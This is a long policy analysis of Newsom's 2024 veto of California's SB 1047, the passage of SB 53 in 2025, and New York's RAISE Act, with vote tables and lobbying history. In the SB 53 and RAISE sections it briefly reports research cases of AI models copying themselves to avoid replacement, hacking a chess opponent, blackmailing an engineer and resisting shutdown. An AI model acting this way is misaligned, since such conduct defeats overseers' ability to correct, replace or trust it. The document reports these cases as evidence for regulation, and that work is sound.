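Opponents had argued that the bill rested on "alarmist fantasies", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Newsom's veto message can be read as rejecting this charge outright. He wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

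Newsom acted on some of this the same day by signing SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which required the state's emergency office to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through mass-casualty events. The office was already studying the energy system with frontier AI companies, and Newsom told it to examine water next and then communications. Ordering this work suggests he thought the danger was at least partly real.

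On the other reading, Newsom repeated the charge that the risks were hypothetical, but as a demand for evidence. He praised work on "demonstrable risks" and his own bills on "specific, known risks", and ended by promising to protect people against "actual threats". Roll Call reported that the eight House Democrats who wrote to him in August had drawn the same contrast between "hypothetical" and "demonstrable" risks. His description of AI as "a technology still in its infancy" also resembles their remark about safety methods. He or his staff may have drawn on the letter, though "in its infancy" is a common phrase.

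Some of these words are ambiguous. When Newsom wrote that the bill wasn't the best protection against "real threats", he may have meant that the threats it addressed weren't real, or that they were real and needed a better bill. He used "demonstrable" when describing federal work on national security, which includes the weapons SB 1047 addressed. He didn't use the word "hypothetical" in the message.

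Twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke about SB 1047 at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). "I can't solve for everything," he added. "What can we solve for?" Because he was still considering the bill, these remarks are better evidence of his thinking than the polished text he published with the veto.

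The second reading therefore explains the decision better. Newsom accepted the argument Representative Lofgren had made to Wiener, that nobody had yet shown enough evidence to justify this law, but rejected the cruder claim that there was nothing to fear. After the veto, Lofgren again said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (KQED, *California Blinks*). Wiener was still responding to the cruder claim when he told KQED, "It's not science fiction at all."

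Newsom's two positions are compatible, because evidence of danger can exist before a disaster. But gathering that evidence requires access to the models, and in 2024 the companies that built frontier models decided what outsiders could inspect. If Newsom wanted early evidence, he had a reason to keep the bill's testing and reporting rules even if he rejected its liability rules. A governor can't sign only part of such a bill, so he would have had to ask Wiener for changes before it passed.

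### What Newsom said before the veto

Newsom had seemed wary of strict rules for months. At a May 2024 symposium, he said the state should respond when AI developers themselves asked for oversight, but warned against overregulating an important industry, according to CALÓ News.

Newsom said the most about SB 1047 at Dreamforce on September 17, in a public conversation with Salesforce's Marc Benioff. He wanted regulation that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness", as Fortune (2024) reported, and worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

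He also told the audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared. He raised both the danger and the cost, but he didn't object that the bill was too narrow until he had to explain the veto.

Newsom presented himself as undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had listened backstage as two AI leaders argued over whether he should sign, one saying "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". With a bill like this, he said, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, arguments made in late September could have decided the outcome. But sounding undecided also keeps both sides friendly and attentive, and White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

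Newsom's silence in the spring and summer also supports this explanation. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office never engaged with Wiener's office while the bill moved through the legislature. Newsom could be more involved when he wanted a bill he could sign. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he published his veto of a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks, and said he had offered several amendments, which its backers had not accepted. No similar offer on SB 1047 is known. He may have thought no amendment could save the bill, or preferred to let the legislature finish before he took a side.

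### The appeals in September

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill on the day it reached Newsom, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They said the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. They also called the bill's requirements "feasible and appropriate" (Transformer, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*). Their statement was probably the supporters' best answer on both danger and cost, because the employees knew the technology and many had a financial interest in the companies' success. But they were a small share of the companies' staff, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

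More than 125 entertainers, including Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, then signed a letter asking Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the Service Employees International Union also supported the bill.

These allies didn't necessarily share the sponsors' fear of catastrophe. Ball wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten concedes that SAG-AFTRA's letter seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. Newsom could infer from the union's support that signing would please an important Democratic group, but he could learn little from it about whether the danger was real.

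Other supporters appealed to him personally. ParentsTogether Action (2024) began its letter "As a parent yourself" and compared AI to social media, another threat that had caught parents off guard. The National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation* describes a press conference that Wiener held during Dreamforce with the organisation, youth groups and doctors. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition. The calls came to about one for every 10,000 Californians. A few dozen calls moved state legislators in the Michigan experiment, but a governor's office hears from the whole state and from many well-connected people.

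The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on August 22 to veto the bill if it passed, calling its requirements "premature". Eight groups made the science-fiction charge in sober language in an August 27 letter to him, calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such event. The groups also cited research concluding that language models could not learn new skills independently and so posed "no existential threat". Even if that were right, a person could still use a model's existing skills to plan an attack.

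In September, opponents in the technology world also issued an *Open Letter*. It stressed open-source AI, investment and small businesses, the concerns Newsom raised at Dreamforce. The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

Newsom's public remarks in September resembled the opponents' letters more than the supporters'. That doesn't prove the letters persuaded him, because he had already warned against overregulation in May, and lobbyists tend to choose arguments that a governor already likes.

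### Money, ambition and allies

Many people who followed the bill thought that politics, not its text, explained the veto. The evidence for each political explanation is uneven.

| Explanation | What is documented | What observers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and revenue | Newsom said that signing "the wrong bills" could hurt the state's competitive strength | He feared losing tax revenue from the technology industry |
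| Donors | More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall | He was repaying them or hoping for more |
| National ambitions | Observers widely expected him to run for president | He wanted to avoid making rich enemies |
| Party allies | Eight House Democrats asked for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill | He deferred to them, or helped Pelosi against Wiener |
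| Personal ties | Benioff was a close friend, and Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist | They had his ear when he decided |

Concern about jobs and revenue is the best-supported explanation, because Newsom talked about competitiveness before he decided. White and Korte explain that California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, and that the technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped to turn a large budget surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them that Newsom was "unlikely to sign a bill with that much organized local opposition". Jim Wunderman, whose Bay Area Council had signed the August 27 letter, said that the bill "would have put the brakes on" AI in California. Both were interpreting the governor's motives from outside. A bill covering a handful of companies would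 probably not have cut state revenue much, though Newsom may have worried about how investors would interpret it.

The argument that donors influenced the veto relies on timing and guesswork. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, gave money to oppose Newsom's recall and later opposed the bill. Transformer reports that he lobbied hard to kill it. Astral Codex Ten infers that Newsom owed him favours, but its author admits not fully understanding why Conway opposed the bill. After the veto, Conway promised to work with Newsom on a "responsible and safe AI regulatory framework", and the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan praised or thanked the governor. Marc Andreessen thanked him for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism". Their gratitude doesn't show that they caused the veto.

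Newsom's presidential ambitions could have been a reason either to sign the bill or to veto it. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that a politician planning to run for president would find it scary to anger technology donors. But the bill polled well, and it had the support of actors and unions whose backing matters in a Democratic primary. Kamala Harris was also the Democratic candidate for president in September 2024, so KQED thought Newsom's ambitions were presumably on hold. Ambition explains the veto only if he expected voters to forget it but investors to remember a signature for years. That is plausible, but nobody has documented that he reasoned this way.

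A photograph in Roll Call shows Lofgren sitting with Newsom at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she and her colleagues asked him to veto the bill. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, praised the veto online less than an hour after he announced it. Both had opportunities to argue for a veto, but no account of what they told him in private has appeared.

The governor's aides denied that he simply sided with the industry. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, said Newsom refused to treat technology companies as either friends or enemies. Dee Dee Myers, his economic development director, said nobody outside California would accuse the state of failing to regulate. Newsom's record partly supports them, since that year he signed limits on addictive social media feeds for children over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

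Newsom didn't routinely veto AI bills. Legislators passed more than 20 in 2024. The governor's office counted 17 that he signed in the 30 days up to the veto, and MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 18. Most of the bills he signed dealt with specific uses or products, such as deepfakes, health insurance decisions or copies of performers' voices. He vetoed two bills on driverless trucks and an earlier bill against arming robots. A leading robot maker supported the robot bill, but he rejected it because he wanted an exemption for the police. The pattern fits his stated preference for regulating uses, but it fits deference to the industry almost as well, because narrow bills usually cost large companies less.

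Political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that a veto may have seemed the safer choice because people in Sacramento couldn't tell how SB 1047 would affect AI and heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous.

When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, he still described his aim as a balance, saying California could protect its communities while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

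### Why legislators didn't try to override the veto

An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly. Wiener would have had to keep all 48, including two Republicans, and find six more among members who had voted no or not voted. Democrats who voted for an override would also have been defying a governor of their own party.

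Legislators had also finished their work in August. To vote on an override, they would have had to return to Sacramento a few weeks before an election, when several of them were running for other offices. Wiener didn't ask them to return, and in his statement on the veto he said he looked forward to working with the governor's expert group in the next session. Newsom had promised to work with the legislature on a new law, so Wiener had more to gain from the governor's goodwill than from a vote he would probably lose.

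The members' failure to override the veto is hardly any evidence of why they had voted for the bill. Those who voted aye because they expected a veto would not have wanted to override it, but those who sincerely wanted the bill could also have done nothing because of the number of votes an override required.

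## Why did SB 53 become law a year later?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both dealt with AI models that could help kill many people or cause enormous damage. Comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on frontier AI laws, but the circumstances had changed as well as the text. Researchers had published new evidence about the risks, a group of experts had reported to Newsom, many Assembly members had left, and the next general election was more than a year away.

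### What Wiener took out

The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with SB 53 as he signed it. Its sources are CalMatters' copy of the SB 1047 digest, the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train | 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
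| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Audits | Outside audit every year from 2026 | None, but developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | Write it before training and publish a redacted copy | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
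| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including those of contractors | Employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency could do it by regulation | A state department advises and the legislature decides |
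| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No duties |

SB 53 kept published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the CalCompute public computing cluster from SB 1047. Wiener dropped the parts that would have let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough. Under SB 53, a large developer chooses its own safety measures, publishes them and must then follow them. The attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't.

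The duty to report incidents is weaker than it sounds. A developer has to report the theft of a model only if it results in death or injury, so the state might not learn of the theft until after an attack, even though the law is meant to prevent catastrophes. Developers also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

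The bill also lists a model "evading the control" of its developer among the ways a catastrophe might happen. This sounds more like science fiction than any other danger in either bill. If members had opposed SB 1047 mainly because its dangers seemed fanciful, they should have objected to SB 53 as well.

SB 53 would also cost companies much less than SB 1047. Its $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in over $500 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, plus damages.

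### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

SB 53 fixed few of the faults that Newsom had found in SB 1047. He had warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. It does drop the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train, so a large model doesn't escape the law because computing gets cheaper. But the new revenue test leaves out more companies. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trained a model as powerful as any of Google's would have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would still have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

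Newsom had also complained that SB 1047 took no account of where people used a model, but SB 53 doesn't either. He had wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology, yet SB 53 is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The California Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature must then pass another bill to change it.

These objections therefore can't have been decisive by themselves, though they may have mattered more against SB 1047, whose duties were heavier. SB 53 did improve on SB 1047 on the two things Newsom had talked about before the veto, cost and evidence. It imposed fewer burdens, and most of its duties would produce information about the risks.

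Supporters now made that second point themselves. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said in Wiener's press release that SB 53 would help provide the evidence needed for informed policy decisions. In 2024 Wiener had answered Newsom's demand for evidence by pointing to the experts who helped write SB 1047. Stuhlmüller's argument was better because it gave people who doubted the danger a reason to support SB 53.

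### What the Senate passed unanimously

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none on May 28, 2025, with three senators not voting. The bill was then mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute, which makes the change from the previous August, when nine senators voted against SB 1047, less remarkable. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, three weeks after Newsom's experts published their final report.

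Senators had treated the early version of the bill as uncontroversial. According to LegiScan, the Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0 in April and recommended it for the next committee's consent calendar, which is for bills expected to face no opposition. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that the Republicans Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Suzette Valladares had voted for it in an earlier committee. Jones and Ochoa Bogh had probably voted no on SB 1047 the previous August.

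On September 13 the Senate concurred in the Assembly's much larger version of the bill, 29–8, again with three senators not voting. At most three of the eight senators who voted no hadn't voted in May, so at least five had switched from aye to no. Republicans, who held ten seats, probably cast all eight no votes.

The Senate's final votes were 30–9 on SB 1047 and 29–8 on SB 53. Wiener had dropped liability, audits and the shutdown rule before the second vote, but support in the Senate was no higher.

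The fall from 37 ayes to 29 is easier to interpret than the change between 2024 and 2025, because the same 40 senators voted both times, less than four months apart. Evidence about the dangers had, if anything, grown over the summer. The biggest change was to the bill's text, and it lost eight votes once it put real duties on AI companies. Party leaders or lobbyists may have asked Republicans to oppose it by then, but if so, the new duties were probably why.

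### How the Assembly moved

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on September 12, according to the California State Assembly's Journal, a wider margin than its 48–16 vote on SB 1047.

| | Aye | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, SB 1047 | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Democrats, SB 53 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Republicans, SB 1047 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Republicans, SB 53 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

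About 92% of Democrats voted aye on SB 53, up from 74% on SB 1047 and close to their average of 95% on all bills. Republicans' votes changed less, and nearly half of them didn't vote. All 14 members who didn't vote on SB 53 voted for another bill that the Assembly took up soon afterwards, so they were at the Capitol.

Twelve members who had voted no on SB 1047 were still in the Assembly. The last column of the next table shows how they voted that day on SB 63, a transportation bill Wiener also wrote.

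| Member | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 63 (same day as SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacqui Irwin (D) | No | Aye | Not voting |
| Cottie Petrie-Norris (D) | No | Aye | Not voting |
| Avelino Valencia (D) | No | Aye | Not voting |
| Jasmeet Bains (D) | No | Not voting | Not voting |
| Diane Dixon (R) | No | Aye | No |
| Kate Sanchez (R) | No | Aye | No |
| Juan Alanis (R) | No | Not voting | No |
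| Laurie Davies (R) | No | Not voting | No |
| Joe Patterson (R) | No | Not voting | No |
| Tri Ta (R) | No | Not voting | No |
| Josh Hoover (R) | No | No | No |
| Greg Wallis (R) | No | No | No |

Five of the twelve switched to aye, five did not vote, and two voted no again. Nobody who had voted for SB 1047 voted against SB 53. The other five no votes came from new Republican members.

All five members who switched to aye appear to have found something in SB 53 itself that they could accept. None of them voted for Wiener's transportation bill, SB 63, so they weren't simply doing him a favour. Irwin and Petrie-Norris weren't following their party out of habit either, since that night they were among nine Democrats who voted against SB 274, which passed with the minimum 41 ayes. Dixon and Sanchez joined every other Republican in opposing SB 63 but broke with most of them on SB 53.

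In June 2024 Irwin had asked why the state shouldn't wait, whether it could hire the right people, how much testing would cost and what Congress was planning. By the time of SB 53, each question had some answer. Newsom's experts had studied the risks, the state no longer needed a specialised board, the bill didn't require any particular tests, and the Office of Emergency Services could accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from her vote which answer persuaded her, or whether she just wanted a lighter bill.

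Petrie-Norris usually sided with business, so her switch is consistent with SB 53's lower cost to companies. Bains, who had told CalMatters about withholding votes from bills that might still improve, moved only from no to not voting. Patterson had complained in 2024 that he had no time to study the latest rewrite of SB 1047. He could have made the same complaint about SB 53, because Wiener amended it on September 2 and again on September 5, a week before the vote. Hoover had asked whether there was a better balance than SB 1047, but he also opposed SB 53, which was much lighter.

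The members who hadn't voted on SB 1047 also divided by party. Democrats Tasha Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen and Sharon Quirk-Silva voted for SB 53. So did Liz Ortega, who had been ill in August 2024 and had supported SB 1047 in committee. Four Republicans, Phillip Chen, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey, again didn't vote. Democrats Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos had voted for SB 1047 but didn't vote on SB 53.

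The Journal records votes but not speeches, so it doesn't show the reasons for these changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan presented the bill after 10 p.m., near the end of a session that ran past midnight. Some members may also have voted after the result was clear, as they had in 2024.

These votes count against the idea that many members supported SB 1047 in 2024 only because they expected Newsom to veto it. If they had, they should have been more cautious about SB 53, which he was more likely to sign, but support rose. This evidence is imperfect because members also had less to fear from the milder bill.

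### What the governor's experts found

After the veto, Newsom set up a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar. It published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17.

Wiener's office quotes the group's conclusion that evidence of two dangers had grown in the three months since the draft: models helping novices make weapons of mass destruction, and people losing control of models. The group based this partly on reports by OpenAI and Anthropic about their own models. It also argued that lawmakers could act on harms they hadn't yet seen, since people could predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. The analogy has a weakness, because physicists understood how a nuclear explosion would work, while researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen.

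The group's better argument was that AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, so a government that waits for evidence may be waiting for facts that only the companies have. The group compared them to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and had hidden it. This argument turned Newsom's demand for evidence into a reason to require disclosure.

The experts also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 follows this advice by excluding harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. They also supported incident reporting by companies and the public, and protection for employees who report dangerous conduct even if it is legal.

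The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection organised much of its analysis around the report. It stated that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", though it later wrote more carefully that the bill included some of them. By the time Newsom signed it, SB 53 departed from the report in several places:

| Subject | The experts' advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Stressed outside evaluation of safety | Wiener removed audits that would have started in 2030 |
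| Size of the company | Warned against general thresholds based on a company's size | Most duties depend on revenue |
| Whistleblowers | Suggested considering protection for a wider range of reports | Covers dangers that break no other law, but only for some employees |

On all three subjects, amendments in the last weeks moved the bill further away from the report. For example, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". So the report influenced which subjects the bill covered, but opponents had more influence over how much it required.

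Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He wrote about balance, California's leadership and the lack of national standards. He didn't mention the report's finding that the evidence had grown, and he didn't write about catastrophe, although he had warned against waiting for one in his veto message.

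### Where the companies stood

Anthropic had been hesitant about SB 1047 but openly supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic wrote that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that other leading developers had adopted similar practices. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic. It would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage by dropping those practices, a danger that Anthropic expected to grow as models became more powerful.

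That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the bill, but the argument is still sound, because a voluntary promise is easiest to keep when competitors have to keep it too. The same argument helps explain why the bill was easy to accept. The bill mostly requires what leading companies already do, so it will change their behaviour only if they later want to stop.

The industry's main lobbying groups had softened their opposition as well. In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They thanked him for recent changes but still wanted 60 days to correct violations and fewer required reports on models that companies use internally. They also called the $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

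In their letter opposing the bill, the groups quoted the report by Newsom's experts. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful and risky model, and argued that a revenue threshold would miss such companies. They were right that the threshold conflicted with the report. But removing the threshold would have extended the heaviest duties to smaller developers, and opponents had attacked SB 1047 in 2024 for burdening startups.

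Five groups opposed SB 53 outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents, although trade groups that represent large technology companies had taken positions. Nine organisations opposed the bill or wanted further changes, and more than 50 supported it. The year before, by Pluribus News' count, SB 1047's opponents had far outnumbered its supporters. The two counts used different methods, but that doesn't explain such a large reversal.

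Opposing SB 53 also seems to have been a low priority for business. CalChamber's 2025 scorecard of legislators' votes included ten bills on AI, privacy and antitrust but not SB 53, while its 2024 scorecard had included SB 1047. CalChamber published the 2025 scorecard in November, so legislators couldn't have been certain which bills would be on it when they voted, but they would have known which ones its lobbyists cared about most.

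### Evidence, cost or cover?

The first possible explanation is that better evidence of danger convinced legislators and Newsom. Some of the evidence in the Assembly committee's analysis was new. In one experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. In another, models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. Anthropic had also reported that, in a test, its Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would be replaced and that the engineer was having an affair.

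Wiener had no examples like these in 2024. They make it harder to call loss of control pure fiction, but they all came from research settings, and committee staff acknowledged that experts still disagreed about the risk. The analysis relied mostly on older evidence about weapons, including the 2022 toxin model and a 2023 exercise in which MIT students used chatbots to identify four viruses that might cause a pandemic.

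Wiener's amendments weakened SB 53 between July and September, even as evidence of danger grew. If that evidence had driven the result, the bill should have become stricter. The evidence may have convinced some people that California needed a law of some kind, but it can't explain why legislators preferred such a light one.

SB 53's lower cost explains more. It fits Anthropic's support, CalChamber's softer position and the votes of business-friendly Democrats such as Petrie-Norris. It also fits Newsom's other decisions that autumn. He vetoed AB 1064, a bill on chatbots and children, although it had passed the Assembly 60–8, the same 52-vote margin as SB 53. CalChamber, which opposed AB 1064, said it would have banned some AI products and let individuals sue. Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated decisions.

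Both bills dealt with harms that people could already see. If Newsom had mainly wanted to avoid regulating speculative dangers, he should have preferred them to SB 53, which dealt with rogue models and biological weapons. But he signed SB 53, which required less of companies.

Lawmakers in other states weren't generally more willing to regulate AI in 2025, so a general change of mood is a poor explanation for SB 53. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, had predicted that broad consumer protection bills would dominate the year. It counted 33 of them, and none made much progress.

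The remaining explanation is that the report let Newsom sign a bill similar to one he had vetoed without appearing to reverse himself. He had chosen the experts, and one of them, Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In the governor's signing announcement, the report's three leaders said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Critics would have found it hard to portray a bill with Li's approval as the work of alarmists.

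Newsom signed SB 53 even though it departed from the report by omitting audits and using a revenue threshold. This supports the explanation that he mainly needed respectable backing, because those departures should have troubled him if he had treated the report as a technical standard. But governors often sign imperfect bills, and the report didn't endorse any particular legislation.

The report protected Newsom from criticism, and Wiener also waited for it before adding the bill's main duties. He thanked the governor's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener said Newsom's office had never engaged with him in 2024 while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. Newsom signed SB 53 six days after receiving it, compared with the 20 days he took to veto SB 1047, which suggests that he had settled most of his doubts in advance.

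Lower cost is the best-supported explanation for the Assembly's votes, and it probably mattered to Newsom too. His experts probably made it easier for him to sign, but their effect is hard to separate from that of lower cost. Separating them would require knowing how he would have treated an expensive bill that the experts supported, or a cheap bill on the same danger if they had never studied it.

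## What carried the RAISE Act in New York?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The bill won far larger majorities than SB 1047 had, and many Republicans voted for it. The Senate vote was 58–1, according to the official transcript (New York State Senate, *Regular Session*, 2025). Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) lists the votes in both houses by party.

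| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 37–1 | 21–0 | 58–1 |
| Assembly | 95–0 | 24–22 | 119–22 |

The transcript supports the Senate figures. It lists 21 Republicans who voted no on two other bills that day, and none of them voted against the RAISE Act. The only no vote came from Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, who gave no reason.

The RAISE Act was one of hundreds of bills that legislators passed in the last days of the session, according to WRVO (2025). Many of them got similar majorities, so the vote totals alone don't show that arguments about AI convinced anyone.

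### How the Senate voted

Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, amended it on June 3 and June 9, according to Open States' *S 6953*. On June 12 the Senate moved it from the Internet and Technology Committee, where it had been since March, to the Rules Committee. The Rules Committee approved it 20–0 (PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*), and the full Senate passed it the same day.

Any senator can ask to "lay aside" a bill for later debate. A Republican did this with two prison bills that afternoon, but nobody did it with the RAISE Act. Only Gounardes spoke on the bill, after the secretary had called the roll, so his speech can hardly have won the vote.

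In this part of the session the secretary read out only the names of senators who voted no. The ayes and noes added up to 59 on every bill, which suggests that a senator who did nothing counted as an aye. California's Assembly doesn't count silent members as ayes. If it had counted the 13 who were at the Capitol that way, SB 1047 would have passed 61–16 instead of 48–16. The counting methods therefore probably explain some of the difference between the two states' majorities.

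The RAISE Act also fits in with the bills around it. These are the results for 20 consecutive bills in the transcript, including the RAISE Act:

| Noes | Number of bills |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| One or two | 6 |
| Five | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 5 |

The last row shows that opposing a bill took little effort. Four of those five bills changed the tax law, and senators voted against them without debate. On the fifth, the secretary announced 15 noes, then 16, then 18, as more senators objected. Republicans who disliked the RAISE Act could have voted no just as easily.

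Republican senators were willing to oppose Gounardes, too. That night, after a long argument, all 21 voted against a bill he presented to lend money to the struggling city of Dunkirk. Fourteen had also voted against another change to the General Business Law, which the RAISE Act also amended. Even a bill on identifying lead water pipes drew six votes against, according to the New York State Senate (2025). The Republican votes for the RAISE Act are therefore informative, but they may show only that nobody had given those senators a reason to object.

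### Ninety minutes in the Assembly

Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the bill on the Assembly floor for about 90 minutes, roughly six times as long as the whole floor debate on SB 1047. Steven Otis, a Democrat, spoke in favour. Republicans asked most of the hard questions.

| Republican member | Question or objection | Bores's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Blumencranz | Why would a plane crash with 110 victims count as a critical harm, but not one with 87? | Existing law covers liability after a disaster, and this bill is about planning for extreme cases |
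| Brian Maher | Could a company face penalties because a spreadsheet sorted names unfairly? | No, a spreadsheet isn't a frontier model and the bill doesn't cover discrimination |
| Daniel Norber | Might the bill scare people, and couldn't federal agencies deal with this? | That depends on which party controls the agencies |
| Mary Beth Walsh | Wouldn't a federal law be better, and would this one hold back AI in New York? | A federal law would be welcome, and this bill would help the industry |
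| Lester Chang | AI might help people steal money and secrets, but where are the deaths? | The greater worry is bioterrorism |
| Michael Novakhov | What is the bill meant to prevent? | Bioterrorism, and models that resist being shut down |

Chang came closest to calling the risks science fiction. He listed uses of AI in marketing, fashion and animation and concluded, "But I don't see deaths." Bores, like Wiener in California, named a way that people might die without showing that it was likely. His examples of models resisting shutdown and even blackmailing developers were closer to evidence.

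Norber mentioned *Terminator 2* only as one extreme in the public debate about AI. He worried that New York would frighten people by admitting that it needed protection from biological warfare. This objection to talking about the danger would apply even if the danger were real.

Blumencranz had a fair point that any cutoff is partly arbitrary. Bores admitted he had chosen a number and said he had to draw the line somewhere. Maher's question was easier to answer because it rested on a misunderstanding. Bores could point out that the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and that it created no new right for individuals to sue. An answer like that could change a legislator's vote even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs about catastrophic risk.

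On cost, Bores repeatedly cited an opponent's memo, which estimated that a company would need one full-time employee to comply with the bill. Even if that employee cost $500,000 a year, that would be half a per cent of what a covered company had spent on training. The estimate is useful because it came from an opponent. But Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seems to have written the memo, and a company that had to comply might have given a higher estimate.

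After the debate, Assembly Republicans split almost evenly, while Senate Republicans, who had no debate, all voted for the bill. Bores's answers may have won over some of the 24 Assembly Republicans who voted for it. The debate may also have given others reasons to vote no, or the members who asked the questions may already have decided. There was no earlier floor vote to compare with this one.

### Seatbelts, airbags and promises

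On the day of the vote, Gounardes asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" He said powerful AI needed basic safeguards too (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

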